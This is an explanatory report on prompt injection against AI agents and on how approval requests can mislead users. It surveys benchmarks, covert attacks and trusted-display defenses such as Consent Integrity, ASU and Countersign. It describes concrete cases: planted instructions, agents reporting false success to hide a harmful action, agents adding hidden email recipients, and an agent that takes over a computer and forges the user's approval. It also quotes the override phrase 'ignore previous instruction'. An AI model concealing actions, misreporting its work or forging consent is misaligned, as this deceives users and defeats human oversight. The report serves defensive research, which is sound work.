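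Such a user gets almost no useful feedback on their decisions. A refused command does not run, so the user seldom finds out whether it would have done harm. An approved command usually works, so approving seems right. Even a dangerous approval may appear to go well, because nothing on the screen shows that a password was stolen. In the example, a user who approved everything without reading would be right 99.9% of the time.

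More feedback would not necessarily help. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that no target had been present. A message after each approval saying that the command was harmless could have the same effect.

People seem to miss more targets when they think targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the real targets. A later experiment suggested that the extra targets helped by making Ts seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. The students improved mainly on targets that resembled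 the added ones, so practice with obviously destructive commands might not prepare a user to notice subtle data theft.

The habit of approving requests is partly an accurate response to the low odds that any one of them is wrong to approve. It is still a bad policy where one mistake does far more harm than a thousand interruptions. A bookkeeper who has approved 500 correct payments has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, but the firm could lose more from a single fraudulent payment than it saved by skipping the checks.

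### Lapses that people do not notice

People may not notice themselves becoming careless, which makes the habit harder to correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users and found that some skipped checks deliberately, while others realized only later that they had done so. One noticed only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

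The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. One program was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could test the code in other ways.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 (79%) of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required minimum, but often by rerunning an example that could not have exposed the problem. In five cases, their own test revealed the defect, but they did not recognize it. Some of the 47.7% who told Salerno and colleagues that they read approval requests carefully may be similarly overconfident.

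A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had just six people, so the result is only suggestive.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51.4% afterward, while their confidence stayed about the same. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but participants also learned from the results about mistakes they had missed, which people rarely do with everyday approval requests.

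Dissanayake and colleagues studied finished code, not approval requests. Defects were also far more common in their tasks than dangerous commands should be in ordinary work. Still, people who miss errors at that rate while feeling sure of themselves are unlikely to notice that they are gradually reading approval requests less carefully.

### Honest and deceptive displays

In Anthropic's experiment, the approval request showed the dangerous command. Yan's requests described what the agent would do, and the reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed could read the code. All of these people could have found the problem on the screen. Users could not have found it in the GhostApproval request, because it showed the name of a harmless file and left out the real destination.

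In the permission game, three threats hid behind the familiar name of a project script, so the command looked routine. Players approved these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the game's other threats that stole data or ran hostile code. The game showed the script's real contents in a log just above the request, so players could have caught the threat. An attacker who also controlled the log could remove that chance.

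Deception can also defeat the shortcuts people use to decide which requests to read closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they did not expect. An attacker who makes a deletion look like an expected, read-only step gives users neither reason to look closely. HAT-Lab's participants seldom reported anything wrong when they saw manipulated output that mostly resembled what they had asked for.

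None of these studies compared honest and deceptive descriptions of the same action, so the size of deception's effect on approval rates is unknown. The effect may be small for tired users. If only 5% of them refuse a plainly dangerous command after 50 requests, a deceptive description can fool at most that 5%. Deception can affect careful users more, because reading every request protects them only when the requests are accurate.

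## Why do tests of model behavior miss deception aimed at the user?

Security researchers usually test agents without a human user. These model-behavior tests score what the model outputs or does, but not what a person sees, believes or approves. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the test defines it. A model can score zero while its users remain easy to deceive, because a false invoice or deceptive form can fool them without the model doing anything the test counts as wrong.

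### How a typical test works

Two test suites from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, established the usual method for these tests. The tester gives the agent a harmless task, plants an instruction in the material the agent will read, and checks whether the agent takes the attacker's action. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, give the example of a bank customer who asks an agent how much they spent in March. One transaction record contains an instruction to change the customer's password. If the agent calls the tool that changes the password, the attack has succeeded.

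AgentDojo contains 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks, set in a simulated bank, travel service, Slack account and office workspace. The simulation carries out each tool call when the model makes it, so nobody gets a chance to refuse. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) explains that in both suites, an attack typically succeeds when an explicit planted instruction leads the model to make a forbidden tool call. Weng objects that this criterion measures whether the instruction redirects the agent, not whether a person approving the action would have known what the agent was really doing.

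Later suites track more of the attack. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) has 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. For example, a user might ask the agent to find the cheapest glasses, and a pop-up might then ask it to find bank details on the computer and enter them in a form. The researchers put a file of fake bank details on an isolated test machine and recorded the agent's actions. Three language models then voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. On some platforms, the attacks deceived agents with control of the whole computer up to 51% of the time, and agents confined to a browser up to 100% of the time.

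Cao and colleagues say that people would typically find these attacks easy to detect, but they assume the user has delegated the task without any further supervision. That assumption fits an agent running overnight, but it makes the results hard to apply to an agent that asks for approval. The test overstates the danger if a user watching the screen would see the pop-up and stop the agent, though a user who saw only the agent's description of its next step might never learn about the pop-up.

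### What do AI companies count as success?

The companies' own reports follow the same approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The card groups its other prompt-injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use. It lists no separate test of what a user would see or approve. The people who take part in such testing act as attackers. The card includes work by external red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and an earlier Anthropic card also lists a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

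Scores on prompt injection tests have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. These are real gains, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users face.

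TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed rarely when attacks came directly through the chat and more often when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra's behavior drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor's. These results measure the models' behavior, not how well users understood it.

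Such figures depend heavily on the setting and the attacker's persistence, even as measures of the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, and fewer than 1% succeeded. When they adapted the attacks to make the requested action look appropriate in context, 96.7% succeeded.

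### When the agent's reply hides the attack

Two models with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how often they warn users about attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarize emails that contained planted instructions and to flag suspicious content. Neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, so both had an attack success rate of zero. But LLaMA-3.3-70B flagged 89.8% of the attacks, while SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection, flagged only 54.6%.

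Lee and colleagues propose splitting the attack success rate in two:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

An attack is covert if the agent's final reply contains no trace of it, and overt if the reply gives the user a chance to notice. A language model classifies each attack, for example by checking whether the reply mentions an account number or action the user never asked about. The attack on the bank customer is covert if the agent reports only the March total and overt if it adds that it changed the password, although the customer still has to read the reply and object.

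*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in 2026 that used a similar idea on a much larger scale. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and produce a reply that hid the attack. Only the action counted in seven scenarios, and only the reply in two. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

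In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Planted text told the assistant to post a one-star review instead and report that the five-star review had gone up. A test that checked only the action, and not the reply, would record the wrong review but not the lie that kept the user from correcting it. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier test suites, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and found that none required concealment.

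Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions also passed that check, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its official success rate. Requiring concealment makes a test more informative about deception, but it can also make a model look safer because the test no longer counts attacks that the reply reveals, even though the user's money may be gone before they read it.

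These rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organizers asked vendors to turn off additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The check on the reply is also only a substitute for a human reader. In one scenario, a reply could earn the highest score for concealment by openly mentioning a harmful command and presenting it as helpful. This scoring is sensible because a false explanation can deceive users, just as silence can, but nobody measured whether users would believe the explanation. A check on the final reply doesn't cover approval requests either, which appear earlier, when the user can still prevent the action.

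### Four ways to lose the same payment

The cases below use one fraudulent payment to show the limits of model-behavior tests. In each, an attacker wants the bookkeeper's firm to send the 1,840 euros for Norwood Print to the wrong account.

| Case | What happens | What a typical test records |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misled and the display is truthful | Planted text makes the model request a payment to a stranger, and the approval request names the stranger | Successful attack |
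| The model is misled and the display is false | Planted text makes the model request the same payment, but the approval request describes it as the Norwood Print invoice | Successful attack |
| The model faithfully relays false content | An ordinary-looking email gives a false account number, and the model copies it | No failure |
| The model is not involved | A server's form asks the bookkeeper to confirm a false account number | No failure, because the model did nothing |

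When planted text misleads the model, the test records the same tool call whether the approval request is truthful or false. But whether the bookkeeper approves the payment could depend on whether the request is truthful. A company's score would stay the same if it made its approval requests more accurate, which would help the bookkeeper, or if it removed the payee's name from them.

A test that scores only tool calls can miss a misled model. In the Gemini demonstration, the harm would have come from the user phoning the number in the false warning, without the model using any further tools.

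Ordinary false content is harder to test because the right answer is less clear. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim contains no planted command and may well be true. An agent that accepts every such claim is easy to deceive, but rejecting them all would delay genuine refunds. They argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid both errors when the agent cannot check the claim.

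A test designer could still include false account numbers and require the agent to compare them with earlier invoices. Choi and colleagues did something similar when they measured how often models mistook an attacker's text for trusted data. But the designer must decide how much a good agent should check, and then whether a user who receives an unverified number was fairly warned.

Better scoring of a model's behavior cannot help when the model plays no part in the deception. A server can send an elicitation form to the user without involving the model, and the folder-trust dialogs in Adversa AI's TrustFall research appeared before the agent began work. Researchers do recognize user interaction as a target. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists it as one of four surfaces that an attacker can exploit, and includes consent prompts and approval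 dialogs in it.

### A hypothetical month with a zero attack success rate

In an invented example, customers of an invoice-paying agent face 340 attacks in one month, each aimed at a payment of 1,840 euros. The model ignores every planted command but copies account numbers from ordinary emails.

| Attack | Attempts | Stopped by the model | Stopped by users | Fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
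| Email with a planted command | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary email with a false account number | 200 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| False form from a connected server | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A test made up of planted commands would give this agent an attack success rate of 0%. Yet half of all the attacks succeed, and customers lose 170 × 1,840 = 312,800 euros. In general:

fraudulent payments = *n*₁ × *s* × (1 − *r*₁) + *n*₂ × (1 − *r*₂) + *n*₃ × (1 − *r*₃)

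Here *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of attacks that use planted commands, false account numbers and false forms, *s* is the attack success rate, and each *r* is the share of fraudulent requests that users refuse. The test measures only *s*. In this example, reducing *s* from 5% to zero would prevent at most five fraudulent payments. Persuading users to check half of the false account numbers instead of a quarter would prevent 50.

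With 10,000 planted commands instead of 100, an attack success rate of 5% would allow up to 500 fraudulent payments, more than the other two kinds of attack combined. But attackers choose the mix of attacks, and they have good reason to abandon planted commands once models reliably ignore them.

### The same model in different software

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents web pages to the model and turns its decisions into clicks and typing. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source harnesses with seven models on 505 attack tasks. Of these tasks, 158 contained planted instructions, 187 involved deceptive web pages, and 160 had the user as the attacker.

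An agent can fail to carry out an attack simply because it cannot operate the page, and an ordinary test would count that as good security. Wu and colleagues avoided this mistake by pairing every attack with a harmless task that required the same steps. They counted a resisted attack as a successful defense only if the agent could complete the harmless version. On that measure, changing the harness could reverse the order of the models:

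| Model | Defense rate in Agent-E | Defense rate in Skyvern 1.0 | Defense rate in Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.79% | 61.94% | 42.89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.21% | 84.86% | 70.48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.19% | 91.55% | 77.59% |

GPT-4o did best of these three models in Agent-E and worst in both versions of Skyvern. Averaged across models, attack success rates ranged from about 20% in Agent-E to 42% in SeeAct. The researchers traced some of the variation to particular design choices. Agent-E's planning component, for example, worked from another component's summary of the task. When they also gave it the user's original request, it stopped 43.59% of the remaining web attacks in a sample of tasks, up from 19.35%.

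Some agents acted unsafely even when the page contained no planted command or persuasive text. In one example, a form for choosing courses included a field for a credit card number, which an agent might fill in as part of the task. In SeeAct, such attacks succeeded about as often as those with planted instructions (50.00% versus 49.37%). Wu and colleagues suggest that an obvious attack sometimes triggers caution in a model that an ordinary-looking field does not. If so, tests full of commands such as "ignore previous instruction" may overstate how safe models are against deception that doesn't use them.

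Wu and colleagues recorded clicks, form entries and other events on the web page, so they could compare very different agents, including commercial ones whose internal workings they could not inspect. But a page records the same click whether the agent's software first showed its user an accurate request, a false one or none. *Harness Matters* is strong evidence that a model's score does not carry over from one product to another, but it does not show which of those products would best inform a person.

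### What model tests do well

Developers have good reasons to keep testing the model. When an attack depends on corrupting the agent, a robust model stops it before any false summary or approval request reaches the user. It also blocks attacks that misuse actions the user has already allowed, when no person would have a chance to intervene.

Better models can protect people from false content too. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the malicious setup instructions in Trend Micro's OpenClaw tests. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Agent-E warned that a product survey asking for a credit card number might be a phishing attempt. Relying on people instead is a weak safeguard, since few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

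Testing models is also cheaper than studying human participants. A company can run hundreds of test cases on every new version of a model, compare the results with last month's, and give the tests to outsiders to repeat. Wu and colleagues ran their full benchmark three times on two of the models, and the results had an average standard deviation of only 1.73 percentage points. Studies of human participants take too long to repeat each time the software changes, which can be every week.

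This is a persuasive case for using model tests to defend against planted commands, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A more capable model can detect a suspicious credit card field, but it cannot determine from a well-written email whether Norwood Print has really changed banks. It also cannot block a form that is never included in its input. To test for those attacks, testers have to examine what the screen shows, how the user responds, or both.

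### Tests that include the screen and the person

The easiest test to add is an automatic comparison of what the approval request displays with what the agent then does. The tester runs the real application and records both, and a program counts any mismatch in the payee, amount or destination as a failure, even if the model behaved perfectly. Such a test could have caught GhostApproval, where the request named one file and the edit changed another. The program must check what is visible on the screen, because the request in Lies-in-the-Loop contained the real command, but too far up for the user to see.

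Once set up, this test takes little more work to repeat than an ordinary model test. The difficult part is writing software that can work out what an action does. Weng built a prototype that analyzes shell commands and tried it on 1,330 examples of ordinary programs put to harmful use. It classified 10.0% of them as harmless. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 commands from a guide to normal usage as impossible to inspect. A bank payment with four labeled fields would be much easier to analyze than an arbitrary command. Even a perfect comparison of the request with the payment would miss a false account number that appears in both, and it would not show whether users understand an accurate request.

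To find that out, researchers need participants who do not know that they are looking for an attack. HAT-Lab and Anthropic's experiment both worked this way, but neither compared a truthful and a false description of the same harmful action. A study could do so by giving each participant ordinary work and one of three requests:

- a harmless action with an accurate description
- a harmful action with an accurate description
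- the same harmful action with a false description

Refusals of the harmless action would show how often people say no for other reasons. The difference in refusal rates between the two harmful requests would show how much the false description mattered. Researchers should randomize both who gets which request and when it appears, so that fast workers do not end up in one group.

Such a study needs many participants. If about 10% of people refuse a request, measuring that share to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 participants at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing three versions would take about 2,600, and a redesigned screen might require a new study. Participants can seldom take part twice, because the researchers reveal the deception afterward. Like HAT-Lab and Anthropic's experiment, such a study would also have low stakes and short sessions.

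A simulated approver avoids most of these drawbacks. A program or a second language model takes the user's place, reads only what the screen displays, and decides whether to allow the action. Irshad and colleagues used a simple program as the approver. Testers can run thousands of trials overnight to check whether a new design withholds information that even a perfectly attentive user would need.

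Real users are much harder to simulate because they get tired, skip long text and trust familiar names. A language model playing the user may read every line, and it may also fall for the same text that deceived the agent. Agreement with human graders doesn't show that a model can predict whether someone would be deceived. The language model that scored some of Wu and colleagues' tasks matched human judgment in 99.55% of the cases they checked, but it was judging whether a response met written criteria.

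In a related test, Anthropic measured how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns on simulated people. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A reassuring result from a simulated approver warrants the same caution until researchers have given the approver the requests from a human study and checked that it approves and refuses them at rates similar to those of the people in the study.

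## Can an approval request be made to show what will actually happen?

Makers of signing software and banking devices faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A digital signature proves that someone's secret key signed a document, but the person signing relies on the screen to know which document it is. According to *What is WYSIWYS?*, by the security company Cryptomathic, its own Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen introduced the name "what you see is what you sign" in 1998 for the guarantee that was missing. It requires the screen to show the real document and the software to refuse to sign if anyone has tampered with it.

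An ordinary computer cannot guarantee that an approval request shows what will actually happen. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS* ("what you see is what you sign"), point out that a signature depends on the integrity of the machine that makes it, which is extremely difficult to assess. A digital document is a string of bits, and even an uncompromised machine shows the signer only one possible representation of them. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" for this reason.

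### Trusted screens in banking and cryptocurrency

The usual remedy is a trusted path, a direct channel between a person and a trusted component. Other software cannot imitate the component or answer for the person. A hardware wallet, for example, is a device that stores the key to someone's cryptocurrency. The computer proposes a transaction, the wallet displays it on its own screen, and the owner approves it with a physical button. Malware on the computer can propose a fraudulent transaction but cannot change what the wallet displays.

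European rules for remote payments also require that the approval code depend on the amount and the payee, that the payer see both, and that a change to either invalidate the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) take this requirement as a model for agents.

A trusted screen can still fail. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Its staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request handed over control of the wallet, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the attackers had broken into the computer of a developer who worked on the web interface where staff reviewed transactions, and had then altered that interface.

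The last person to sign, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou, had a hardware wallet but said he did not check the transaction on its screen, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) warns of "blind signing", in which the signer cannot see the transaction's details. It recommends using a separate computer to compare a long code identifying the transaction, byte by byte, with the code on the wallet. Few people would do this reliably for every payment.

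### Why are agents harder than wallets?

A hardware wallet is a trusted device that writes the description of what the user is approving, because the computer may be compromised. In many agents, this description is written by the model, which an attacker may have corrupted. Weng concludes that something outside the agent must write it. In this approach, called trusted rendering, a component that neither the agent nor outside content can alter produces the text of the approval request from the real action.

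That component also has more to translate. A simple wallet payment needs only light decoding before a person can read it, but a coding agent's action reaches the operating system as a low-level event, such as starting a program, opening a network connection or writing a file. An attacker can also encode a command so that even an exact copy is unreadable.

Some commands are easy to read but reveal little about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the script may contain any code. A trusted component that displayed only the exact command would be accurate but would barely help the user decide whether to approve it.

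### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

In June 2026 Weng proposed a standard for approval requests called Consent Integrity. It sets four conditions for every action with serious consequences:

- A trusted component computes the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords and whether it destroys anything permanently.
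- The request and the person's answer travel through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer.
- The software carries out only the action that the person approved.

In the invoice example, a trusted part of the host application would intercept the call to the bank's server and use its contents to write the approval request, which would ask the bookkeeper to approve paying 1,840 euros from the business account to the account ending in 3307. The model's sentence "This is the invoice you asked me to pay" could appear only if labeled as the agent's claim. The agent could not click "Allow" itself. If the account number changed after the bookkeeper clicked, the application would refuse to send the payment.

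These conditions would expose a payment disguised as a draft, but not a false account number in the supplier's email, because that number would appear in both the request and the payment. The host application also has access only to the call, so the bookkeeper would still have to trust the bank's server to do what the call requests.

No software can determine what every program will do, so the condition that the description include every important fact cannot be fully met. Weng therefore defines a weaker condition that developers can meet. An analyzer reports every security fact it can reliably establish and applies the label "uninspectable" to any action it cannot classify. The aim is to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a risky action runs before the person has seen either the relevant fact or that label.

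### What happened when Weng built the weaker version?

Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, decodes disguised commands and opens the scripts that a command would run. It also tracks where files came from so it can warn when an agent is about to run something it downloaded. To limit approval fatigue, it lets actions that look harmless go ahead without an approval request.

To test it, Weng used two public collections that other people had compiled. One documents ways to misuse ordinary programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 risky commands:

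| What the prototype did | Risky commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named a specific danger | 405 | 30.5% |
| Labeled the command uninspectable | 792 | 59.5% |
| Let the command pass silently | 133 | 10.0% |

The 10.0% includes some mild cases. Of the 133 commands, 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 wrote to files inside the project that could do harm only in a later step, and eight did something basic, such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were real failures of analysis, in which a familiar program did something the prototype did not recognize.

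The other collection contains 28,798 examples of normal command usage. The prototype labeled 87.0% of them uninspectable and would have requested approval for 95.9%. The approval rate would probably be lower in everyday work, because the collection covers more than 6,500 programs and most people use a small number of common ones.

Both results depend on a list of programs that the prototype trusts. Every risky command that passed silently used a program on the list, while 83.4% of the ordinary commands were uninspectable only because their program was not on it. Removing a program from the list stops an attacker from misusing it silently, but adds an approval request each time someone uses that program normally. With an empty list, people would have to approve every command.

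Better analysis can reduce silent passes without changing the list. When Weng extended the prototype to recognize more kinds of dangerous reads and writes, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng gives no matching figures for ordinary commands, and expects that much more improvement would require watching what programs do as they run.

The uninspectable label is also a poor guide to danger. It appeared on 59.5% of the risky commands but on 87.0% of the ordinary ones, so a user who saw it would have no reason to become more suspicious. The weaker version of Consent Integrity counts a labeled command as a success because the software disclosed that it could not inspect the command, even though the user must still decide whether to approve it with little information.

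Weng also wrote 22 attacks modeled on Lies-in-the-Loop. The prototype explained 17 and labeled the other five uninspectable. An approver relying on the agent's description would have accepted all 22. Weng warns that these results are flattering because the same person wrote the attacks and the analyzer. Weng did not run the prototype with a real agent. Weng built the analyzer, the description and the check that the approved action is the one that runs, but assumed that the agent could not bypass them and that there was a trusted path to the user.

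### Three later designs

Three designs published in September and October 2026 supply some of the missing parts. The Verifiable Action Card, by Irshad and colleagues, is for agents that operate a web browser. ASU (Agent Step-Up), by Kodathala and colleagues, uses a passkey, a signing key on the user's phone. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) defines "inalienable human-in-the-loop" approval, which an agent cannot give itself even if it has taken over the user's computer. Its phone-based prototype is called Countersign.

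| | Verifiable Action Card | ASU | Countersign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must trust | The browser's own code and interface | A separate gateway computer and the phone | The phone, Apple's or Google's checks on it, and the service that carries out the action |
| What the user sees | The kind of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount | Every argument of the tool call | The message that the service wants approved |
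| How consent is tied to the action | The browser checks the key details again on sending | The phone signs a code computed from the whole call, and the gateway runs only its stored copy | The phone signs the message, and the service checks the signature |
| What the researchers built | A working browser | A working gateway and phone page | A working service and phone apps |
| Main evidence | Trials with a simulated user | Trials with simulated users and language models, and formal proofs | Formal proofs |

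The formal account of deceptive approval requests had the software compute the description from a page's label and the model's text. The Verifiable Action Card replaces that rule with

σ = g(θ(a), I)

where θ(a) is the action's true parameters and *I* is the user's instruction. The browser reads θ(a) from the form the agent is about to submit, including hidden fields. It then compares the parameters with *I* and marks the action as elevated risk if, for example, the user never mentioned the recipient. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page cannot restyle or cover it, and the default answer is to deny.

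ASU takes the agent's tool call to a gateway on another computer. For the invoice, the gateway would write the payee, account number, amount and reference in a standard format, Δ, and compute a digest:

h = H(Δ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that in practice changes whenever the text does. The bookkeeper's phone displays a card made from Δ. If the bookkeeper approves, the passkey signs a challenge computed from h and a number that the gateway uses only once. The gateway then makes the payment from its own copy of Δ, whatever the agent sends afterward. But the passkey cannot display what it signs, so the bookkeeper depends on the gateway's page to show the right card.

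With Countersign, the bank itself would require the signed approval. The phone app would show the bookkeeper the bank's message and sign it after a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues leave the wording of that message to the service, so Countersign provides a trusted path but does not solve the translation problem that Weng worked on.

### Tying consent to the action

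Existing agent software often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building or running agents, and were able to measure how firmly eight approval mechanisms tied an approval to its action. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let someone change the action after the user had approved it.

They also tested elicitation forms in the Model Context Protocol's official software. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and each went through once the user accepted. Accepting the form did not commit the server to any particular payment.

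Tying the approval to the exact action works well against changes made after the user approves. In simulated attacks, Kodathala and colleagues altered a call after approval, reused an old approval, extended a standing permission to a new recipient and redirected a file link. All four always succeeded when approval covered a session in general, and none succeeded against ASU. The Verifiable Action Card also stopped a web page that switched the payee as the payment was being sent.

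These results are convincing even without human participants because the software, rather than a person, makes the comparison. Kodathala and colleagues also verified ASU's main properties with Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols. The proof that a person approved every executed action assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that an attacker cannot register the first passkey, and that the page shows the card that matches the signature.

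### How much does a truthful description help?

Irshad and colleagues found that, across five models, 78% of attacks succeeded without an approval step and none succeeded with the Verifiable Action Card. The card only slightly reduced the completion rate for users' legitimate tasks, from 80% to 78%.

The attack success rate was zero largely because the simulated user refused every action that the browser had marked as elevated risk. An attack could succeed only if the browser failed to mark it. The experiment therefore shows that the browser recognized all the attacks in the test, which is useful, but a browser that recognizes an attack could also block it without asking the user.

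The label-based request stopped few attacks, and Irshad and colleagues attribute the card's entire advantage over it to the card's truthfulness. But their simulated user looked for alarming words in the label-based request, whereas it followed the risk rating on the card. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of better information with the effect of a built-in recommendation.

The legitimate tasks were also well suited to the card. They either involved no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount supplied by the user. The bookkeeper identified the payment only as "the Norwood Print invoice that arrived this week", without giving an amount or an account number. Under the published rules, the card would mark the honest payment of 1,840 euros as elevated risk, and the simulated user would refuse it. Real users who delegate such details would often see the warning on legitimate payments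 and might learn to ignore it.

Kodathala and colleagues tested several kinds of simulated user. In one test, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while it requested something else. When the approval request used the agent's description, the attack succeeded in 54% of attempts. With ASU's card and a simulated user who compared it exactly with the task, 3% of attempts succeeded, all through actions that the gateway's settings allowed without approval.

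The card also includes the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Even with the card, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against a simulated user who believed that explanation. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%. An application that shows accurate information next to a persuasive false explanation may therefore protect only users who already know which to believe.

Leaving out details is also risky. In another test, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed everything. The short version could not show an extra recipient or altered text in an email.

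Some companies already let language models approve actions, so Kodathala and colleagues showed the same requests to 15 models. In one request, an agent wanted approval to email a report to the user's boss, as instructed, but had added an attacker as a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. Across all 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the cards.

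The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the cards, and none when shown the agent's descriptions. Most of these refusals occurred because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real report, and the models objected to it. Without those cases, the figure would have been about 2%. The results are good evidence that the agent's descriptions had left out what an attentive reader needed, but they don't show that a busy person would read the card as thoroughly as a model does.

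### Does approval need a second device?

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a trusted request on the agent's own computer that used no phone or signature. The two designs gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated user. The other three differed because ASU offered an "allow similar" option, so the second device made no measurable difference.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from using a phone, because their attacker corrupted the agent but never the computer's display. The argument for a phone concerns an attacker who also controls the display, which is the case Breckenridge and colleagues analyze.

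Suppose an agent has taken over the bookkeeper's computer, and the bookkeeper and the bank can communicate only through that computer. If they share no secret in advance, the agent sees everything the bookkeeper sees. It can work out what the bookkeeper would send to approve a payment and send that itself, so the bank receives the same message whether or not the bookkeeper agreed. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that an approval system cannot be secure in this situation if it accepts every genuine approval.

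A trusted device outside the agent's control is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It must also either show the person something the agent cannot read or receive something from the person that the agent cannot forge. Its connection to the bank must meet a similar condition. In practice, the device has to prove that it generated its own key, or the agent could register a different key and pose as the device.

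Many familiar products fail this test:

| Device or method | Secure if the agent controls the computer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | No | The agent may be able to read or imitate the message |
| App with "approve" notifications | No | The service cannot verify that the genuine app holds the key |
| Security key without a screen | No | It cannot show the user which action it is approving |
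| Hardware wallet with a key the owner can copy | Only if the owner keeps the key from the agent | The owner could hand over the key |
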